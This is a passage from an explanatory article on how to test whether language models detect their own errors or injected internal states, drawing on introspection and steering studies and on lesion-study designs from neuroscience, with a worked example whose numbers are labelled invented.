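Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, questioned whether the reports are specifically about the injection. In Lindsey's experiment, only the runs with an injection were unusual, so a model could succeed by detecting anything odd. The three researchers added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but did not change its activity.

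Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported an injection in this condition too. Singh and colleagues then asked the models to choose whether the text had changed, their activity had changed, or nothing had changed. Llama performed near chance and tended to answer that its activity had changed, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had. Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports fit a general sensitivity to irregularities.

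However, not every irregularity has this effect. Lederman and Mahowald inserted a stray word such as "Bread" as the models' reply to the instructions, and this alone caused no false alarms. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), Gemma 3 27B was given a grey image while a concept was injected. In 35% of trials, it named the concept as a thought without claiming to see it in the image, so at least one model can sometimes distinguish an injected concept from its input.

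Part of the dispute is about definitions. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* counts detecting an anomaly as introspection if the report depends on an internal change and doesn't just put that change into words. Singh and colleagues require the model to represent facts about its own states. They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever activity passed a threshold. The rule's reports would be accurate, but few people would call this self-monitoring.

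### Training models to detect steering

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report injections and name the injected concept. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections of new concepts and named 71.2% correctly, with no false alarms. Before training, it had detected 7.9%.

In Gemma 2 9B, detection remained high for directions similar to those used in training but fell below 10% for dissimilar ones. Training had also taught the models to ignore random directions, so they had not become general detectors of unusual activity. Removing a few attention heads at a time barely affected detection, which suggests that no small group of heads is responsible for it.

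Detection also didn't help the models resist steering. The researchers steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions, and all five gave the intended wrong answer more often after training. In Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 14% to 40%. One reason is that the untrained models often produced nonsense under strong steering, which didn't count as the intended answer. Training also damaged Gemma's other abilities, and its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 83% to 13%. The result therefore doesn't show that detection itself makes a model easier to steer.

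A model can learn to report a disturbance without learning to correct its effects. Llama-3.3-70B, by contrast, corrected its answers without reporting the steering.

### Is this the same as noticing a mistake?

An injected concept creates unusual activity but not necessarily a wrong answer. A model can also make an ordinary mistake while its activity looks completely normal, for example when it states a false fact it has learned. A detector of unusual activity would miss this mistake, and it might flag a correct answer given during an injection.

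Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to detecting a mistake. He asked Claude which word came to mind when it read a sentence, but replaced its answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". He then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually called the word an accident. When he added the direction for "bread" to Claude's activity while it read the sentence, Claude more often accepted the word as intended. Adding the direction for another word didn't have this effect, nor did adding the one for "bread" after the answer.

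Like McKenzie and colleagues' control, which removed the disturbance, this experiment kept the text the same, but it changed the activity before the text. Claude's judgement changed, so it could not have depended only on the text. The injection might have made the sentence seem to be about bread, but Lindsey checked that Claude could still copy it accurately.

The process resembles the mismatch account of the ERN, in which the brain compares a response with the one it should have made. It could catch a slip, where the output differs from what the model was about to produce, but not a wrong answer that the model was already set to produce.

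Even these two abilities seem to rely on partly different processing. Claude Opus 4.1 was best at reporting injected thoughts when they were injected about two-thirds of the way through its layers. For the replaced word, injections worked best just past the middle and didn't work at the later layer.

Gemma 3 27B would allow a more direct comparison, because researchers have studied both its reports of injections and its judgements of its own trivia answers. Those judgements use information stored at the end of the answer and the line break after it, while its reports of injections depend on the gates. One could reset the gates while Gemma checks its answers. If d′ fell, the two abilities would share a mechanism. If Gemma only said "No" more often, the gates would be controlling its choice of word. Half the questions should ask whether the answer is right and half whether it is wrong, so that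 "No" doesn't always mean Gemma has found an error.

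## Which experimental designs carry over to neural networks

Many difficulties of brain research don't arise with neural networks. An experimenter can copy a network exactly, ask a damaged and an undamaged copy the same question, and change any component without touching its neighbours. The experimenter doesn't have to rely on small groups of patients, and the network doesn't heal or tire between tests. But some designs used in brain research rely on features that networks lack, such as responses that take time and tissue that can relearn.

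| Brain design | Network counterpart | What improves | What breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localising by contrast | Probes that compare right and wrong answers | Access to every component at once | No agreed equivalent of a brain region |
| Single lesion | Ablating one component | Exact and reversible | Unnatural activity; backups hide the loss |
| Double dissociation | Two ablations and two tasks | Random ablations show what chance produces | Can occur without separate parts |
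| Timed disturbance | Ablation at one layer and token | Exact position | Order replaces clock time |
| Added activity | Steering or patching | Can replay a recorded state | May activate dormant pathways |
| Joint lesion | Ablating parts separately and together | Thousands of combinations | Too many combinations to test them all |
| Before-and-after comparison | The same model before and after ablation or training | No practice or fatigue | Fixed weights cannot relearn |

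### A complete lesion study that explained little

Cleaner experiments may not be enough. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of brain research to a chip that engineers understand completely, the processor of the Apple I and early Atari consoles. They ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on an exact simulation of the chip, then removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether each game still started.

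Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the three games, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. Each transistor helps to carry out a simple function, such as addition, that isn't specific to any game. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading" because someone who didn't know the chip might conclude that it had special transistors for Donkey Kong.

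Recording was no more reliable than lesioning. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they were not directly involved in setting it. More precise lesions would not have helped, because the simulation already had no noise, no damage to neighbouring parts and no recovery.

Experiments on language models can mislead in a similar way. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) searched five models for the components used in six tasks, including addition and school science questions. For each example, they selected the 10% of attention heads and neuron blocks with the largest estimated effect, then kept those selected in at least half of the examples. Switching off a task's own components lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off another task's components.

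Individual neurons were far more specific, with a gap of 29.4 points. But the neurons that recurred across examples made up only about 4% of those selected for a typical example, compared with 89% for heads and blocks. Researchers therefore had to choose between a stable set of parts that served every task and a specific set that changed from one example to the next.

Jonas and Kording suggest that their lesions taught them so little partly because starting a game uses many of the chip's functions at once. The lesions might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Experiments on error monitoring can come closer to isolating one operation by having a model make two judgements about the same answer, only one of which concerns errors.

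The chip experiment also used only the simplest kind of lesion. Other designs would probably have shown that the supposed Donkey Kong transistors were not specific to that game. Tests on more programs would have shown that removing one of these transistors also stops some other programs. Restoring that transistor's activity in an otherwise disrupted chip would not have started the game. Removing several transistors at once could have shown whether any of the 1,565 that seemed useless were compensating for each other's loss.

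Even then, the researchers would not have learned how the chip adds two numbers. Jonas and Kording regard locating a function as only the first step towards understanding it. But these designs could disprove the narrower claim that certain components help a model tell its errors from its correct answers.

### Finding candidates and removing them one at a time

Comparing activity on right and wrong answers works better in a network than in a brain, because researchers can record every component. The comparison still identifies only candidate self-checking circuits, since probes could predict Gemma's verdict from tokens that had no effect on that verdict.

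It is also unclear what kind of part to look for. A candidate could be a head, a neuron, a latent or a connection, at one token or at all of them. Li and Subramani used two methods to estimate which heads and blocks mattered for the same task, and the two resulting sets had an overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical. The sets that one of the methods produced for two different tasks overlapped more (0.56).

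Several circuits may be able to do the same job. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for small sets of connections that could choose the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. They penalised the search for reusing connections it had already found. The search found two sets, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, with only 96 in common. With all other connections switched off, each set chose the right name every time.

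The search may explain part of this result, because GPT-2 has more than 30,000 such connections and some combinations may solve the task in isolation without contributing much to it in the intact model. With the first set switched off, the rest of the network chose correctly only 46% of the time, no better than guessing between two names. It still contained 93% of the second set, so a circuit that works alone may not work as a backup.

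Single ablations are easy to carry out incorrectly. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, checked existing code for switching off individual attention heads in GPT-2 small. The code acted after the model had mixed the output of all the heads, so it removed a little of many heads' output instead of all of one head's. Huang moved the ablation to just before the mixing and compared the two versions on a copying task. The two versions' results for the 144 heads were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads shared no heads.

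The choice of measure can also hide an effect. GPT-2 small got none of Huang's addition problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct answer, which can fall even when accuracy is already zero. A study of error monitoring would have a similar problem if the model hardly ever flagged its errors, because an ablation could hardly lower the number it flagged.

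Even a correctly placed ablation can create activity that the model never produces in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention do this. The abnormal activity can be harmless, but it can also activate hidden pathways that produce the behaviour the researcher predicted. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the effects of a lesion as a stress test, not as a description of what the lesioned component normally does. Replacing a component's activity with its activity on another real question should keep the model closer to its normal state than setting that activity to zero.

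### Double dissociations without separate parts

In a double dissociation, one lesion impairs ability A but not B, and another impairs B but not A. For example, the monkeys bet badly about either early or late pictures, depending on where researchers injected the muscimol. Neuropsychologists have traditionally taken this pattern as evidence that the two abilities depend on separate parts of the brain.

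Research on artificial networks has cast doubt on inferring separate modules from a double dissociation. *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) examined a network that pronounced words by way of their meaning and had no separable components. Damaging it still produced a double dissociation between reading concrete and abstract words.

Chance can also produce an apparent double dissociation. If researchers damage many copies of a network at random, most copies will do about equally badly on two tasks, but a few will do much worse on one task or the other. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism as the two tails of this distribution.

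In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria defends a more limited version of the traditional inference from double dissociations to separate parts. In networks large enough that no single neuron mattered, damage usually produced a dissociation in only one direction, because items that followed a consistent rule survived better than exceptions. A double dissociation could still arise without separate parts if the network had seen the exceptions much more often in training.

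He also warns about tasks that depend on one resource in different ways. Suppose a patient with mild damage scores 90% on task 1 and 70% on task 2, while a patient with severe damage scores 20% and 40%. Each patient does better on a different task, but the first outscores the second on both, so damage to a single resource could explain the results.

A double dissociation can be more convincing in a language model than in a brain because it is possible to measure how often one would arise by chance. Researchers can ablate a thousand random sets of components and count how many separate the two abilities as clearly as the candidate sets do.

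Researchers can also check that their methods find a separate part when one is known to exist. *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* does this for brain mapping, using simulated deficits that depend on one or two known regions. In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025), small networks had a built-in "self-model" that supplied their confidence. Removing it barely changed their accuracy (88.2%, compared with 88.5%), but the AUROC for confidence fell to 0.50, which is chance. Because the networks were designed this way, the result is a check on the method, not evidence that language models contain anything similar.

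### Layers and tokens instead of clock time

Silencing a mouse's frontal pathway for three seconds at a time showed roughly when the animal needed it. In a language model, researchers can intervene at an exact layer and token. Doing so in Gemma showed that its error detection depends on the last answer token at some layers but not at later ones.

The order of layers doesn't measure elapsed time. A model runs through the same layers at every token, however hard the question is, so it has no direct counterpart to post-error slowing or to the ERN's peak at about 100 ms. If a model reasons in writing, researchers could count the tokens it writes after a mistake, but a longer text may reflect a habit of writing "wait" rather than extra care.

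Another difference is that brain regions can send signals back and forth during a single response, whereas a late layer of a language model can influence the early layers only through the words the model writes. An ablation that lasts one token may therefore miss a check the model makes a few words later, as may have happened with the larger CountDown model.

### Adding activity

Patching can replay a recorded state, which an electrode cannot do. A researcher can copy one component's activity from a run with a wrong answer into a run with a right one. If the model then rejects the right answer, that component can pass on an error signal. Patching also suits the question of how neurons are involved in the causal chain from stimulus to behaviour, which Jones and Kording (2019), in *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation question*, consider central to much of neuroscience.

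A patched signal may not take its usual route. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which patching succeeded through a dormant pathway, although Wu and colleagues dispute how common this is. It also cites evidence that interactions with other components distort the results more when the two runs used for patching differ greatly. Researchers should therefore use runs that are as similar as possible, such as runs on the same question followed by a right and a wrong answer of the same length.

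### Joint lesions and many combinations

Lesioning several parts together gains the most from the move to networks, because nobody can try thousands of combinations on one brain. Switching off one part at a time can miss most of an effect. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied models that answer questions about pictures and sometimes rely on prior knowledge instead of what the picture shows. In Qwen-VL 7B, switching off 21 attention heads that promote prior knowledge changed many answers, but 85.5% of those answers stayed the same when the heads were switched off one at a time. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, so redundancy varies between models.

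Comparing the effect of removing two parts together with the sum of their single effects helps show how the parts are related. If the parts can replace each other, as the last answer token and the line break partly can, the joint effect is larger than the sum. If they form a chain, the joint effect is smaller than the sum, because removing either one breaks the chain and removing the other as well has no further effect.

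*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) reports that turning off certain attention heads and neurons together in AlphaMed-8B, a medical model, had an effect about 24% smaller than the sum of their separate effects. The paper's interpretation is redundancy, but the same result would occur if the heads acted through the neurons. The finding rests on a single measurement that nobody has repeated.

Single lesions can mislead even in a tiny network. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, evolved a 19-neuron network to play Space Invaders. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play. Removing neuron 0 with all its connections had little effect, but removing only its connection to itself did more damage than any other single lesion.

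Neuron 0 controlled the action "do nothing", and its connection to itself kept it inhibited. When that connection was removed, input from another neuron made "do nothing" win over the other actions, and the player froze. Removing that input as well restored normal play. Brain researchers have seen similar recoveries in animals after a second lesion, but here the weights were fixed, so relearning played no part.

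To capture such interactions, Fakhar and Hilgetag measured each part's contribution across many combinations of lesions, using a quantity from game theory called the Shapley value:

contribution of part i = average of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Part i's contribution is the average change in the network's performance, v, when i is added to S, the set of parts already present. The average covers every order in which the parts could be added one by one to an empty network. In the earlier example, two routes each catch 60% of errors alone and 84% together. Each route adds 60 points if it comes first and 24 if it comes second, so its contribution is 42 points, and the two contributions add up to 84. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important neuron in the network, although removing it alone did almost nothing.

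The number of combinations to test rises steeply with the number of attention heads. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets, so researchers have to test a random sample of combinations.

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, applied the method to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 256 "experts", blocks of neurons that each process only some of the tokens. The model normally solved about 65% of a set of school math problems. Removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic lowered its accuracy by 14%, and removing just one of the most important experts had a similar effect. Removing the 40 most important experts reduced its accuracy to zero.

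Researchers could apply the same method to error monitoring by measuring AUROC for errors instead of accuracy. But each combination leaves out half of the parts on average, so many of the measurements might come from models too damaged to answer. The Shapley value is also a single number for the whole task, so, as *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* points out, it doesn't show when a part contributes. Testing combinations of a few suspected parts at particular layers, with the rest of the model intact, would reduce both problems.

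### Before and after a change

Finches sang almost normally within days of losing the brain region Nif, but an ablated language model won't recover with time because its weights stay fixed. Researchers could train the model further with the component still off. Bullinaria notes that relearning can alter the pattern of deficits after damage, so a recovery would show that other parts can learn the component's function, but not that they performed it before the ablation.

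Researchers can also compare a model before and after training. Yax and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten models to predict whether they would answer factual questions correctly. On questions close to the training data, the models' confidence followed their accuracy. In other subjects, it followed how strongly the model favoured a single answer, so it could be high even when that answer was wrong. Better predictions after training therefore don't by themselves show that a model has acquired a general ability to detect its errors. Training also changes many weights at once, so this comparison can't locate the parts responsible for the improvement.

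### A worked test with invented numbers

A convincing test would combine several of these designs. All the results in the following example are invented.

A model answers 1,000 questions, 700 of them correctly, and then judges each answer. Researchers use a separate set of questions to choose two candidate circuits, A and B. They switch off one circuit at a time while the model judges the same 1,000 answers again.

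| Condition | Wrong answers flagged (of 300) | Right answers flagged (of 700) | d′ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 120 (40%) | 35 (5%) | 1.39 | 1.64 |
| A off | 45 (15%) | 35 (5%) | 0.61 | 1.64 |
| B off | 45 (15%) | 7 (1%) | 1.29 | 2.33 |

The threshold, −z(false-alarm rate), is the level of evidence above which the model outputs "error", measured in standard deviations above the average for right answers.

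Ablating A makes the model much worse at telling wrong answers from right ones but leaves its threshold for reporting an error unchanged. Ablating B makes the model flag fewer answers, both right and wrong, mostly because it raises that threshold. Counting caught errors would miss this difference, since each ablation reduces detections by 75.

With 1,000 questions, A's loss of 0.78 is almost five times its standard error if the runs are treated as independent. B's loss of 0.10 is half its standard error, so the true loss could be anywhere from zero to about 0.5. Two more false alarms would lower B's d′ to 1.19, and two fewer would raise it to 1.41. The researchers can reduce this uncertainty by adding thousands of questions, which is impossible in a stroke study.

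The equal spread that d′ assumes is another possible source of error. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) tested this assumption in four models, measuring confidence by the probability of an answer's tokens. A slope of 1 would mean equal spread, but the models' slopes ranged from 0.78 to 1.18. If the slope in the example were 1.18, raising the threshold until false alarms fell to 1% would leave 44 detections and a d′ of 1.27, almost the same as the result for B.

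The researchers should also record how strongly the model favours "error" over "correct" for each answer and calculate the AUROC from these scores, because a change in the threshold alone does not affect the AUROC.

### Other explanations for the loss

A's effect on d′ does not yet show that A is a self-checking circuit, because A might store facts that the model needs both to answer and to check its answers. The researchers can test this by switching A off while the model answers. If accuracy fell from 70% to 55%, poorer knowledge could explain the poorer checking, but this explanation would be much less likely if accuracy stayed at 70%.

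Researchers should also ablate random sets of components, matched to A in number, type and layer. A handful of sets is not enough. For example, one criterion in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) allows one random set in five to do as much damage as the candidate, and a randomly chosen set would meet that criterion one time in three. The accepted candidates in the study's standard models did more damage than all five random sets. Huang compared each candidate with 1,000 random sets.

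Large circuits can make a fair comparison impossible. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), one group contained 443 of a model's 1,024 heads, which left too few other heads for a separate control group matched by layer.

Outperforming random sets is also a fairly easy test to pass. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), all 75 circuits outperformed every one of their 100 random controls. Huang's five selected heads also passed, but their effect was not clearly specific to copying. A test of whether they damaged copying more than addition, relative to random heads, gave a p-value of 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger rerun.

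A judgement unrelated to errors is a stricter test of specificity. Researchers could ask the model whether its answer is a person's name, just as patients reported a blinking frame. This judgement and the one about errors should be about equally difficult, and the correct response to each should sometimes be "yes" and sometimes "no". If switching off A also lowered d′ for names from 1.4 to 0.6, A would be needed for judging answers in general.

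The next step is to look for components that can take over when A is removed, since the model still has a d′ of 0.61 without it. If removing another component alone doesn't change d′, but removing it together with A lowers d′ to 0.1, the two can probably replace each other to some extent.

In the restoration test, the researchers replace the answer with averages, which lowers d′ to almost zero, and then restore only A's normal activity. A recovery of d′ to 1.0 would show that A can carry most of the signal. As a control, restoring other components of the same size in the same layers should raise d′ much less.

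The researchers can then try to produce false alarms by copying A's activity from wrong answers into runs with right ones. If A signals errors, the model might flag 300 of the 700 right answers instead of 35. Copying A's activity from other right answers should leave the figure near 35, and neither change should affect the judgement about names. If the model writes out its reasoning, the researchers should also give that text to an unaltered copy of the model, in case the text alone reveals the error.

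Finally, the result should hold for new tasks and models. Kumaran and colleagues found that their error-detection signal transferred between trivia questions and judgements about whether one sentence follows from another, but the directions that predicted successful corrections did not. Heads and layers do not correspond one to one across models, so researchers would have to repeat the whole search in each new model rather than ablate the same layer.

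### Results that would reject a candidate

Finding no effect when only A is off would not rule out a role for A, because a backup could hide it. Before the test, the researchers should set the largest change in AUROC they would treat as no change, and use enough questions to detect anything larger.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| AUROC stays the same with A and its suspected backups off, and restoring A does not help | Reject A as a self-checking circuit |
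| A's removal harms the judgement about names just as much | Reject the claim that A is specific to errors |
| The model flags fewer answers of both kinds, but AUROC stays the same | Reject the candidate as an error detector; it affects the threshold |
| Random sets of the same size often do as much damage | Reject the claim that A has a special role |
| Answers become less accurate as well | Compare error detection again at equal task performance |
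| AUROC falls only when A and a backup are both off | Keep A as one of several parts that carry the signal |

Given the first result, A could still work together with a part nobody has tested, but the researchers would need new evidence before calling A a self-checking circuit. B would fail as an error detector if its AUROC stayed the same with more questions, though it could still help set how readily the model reports a mistake.
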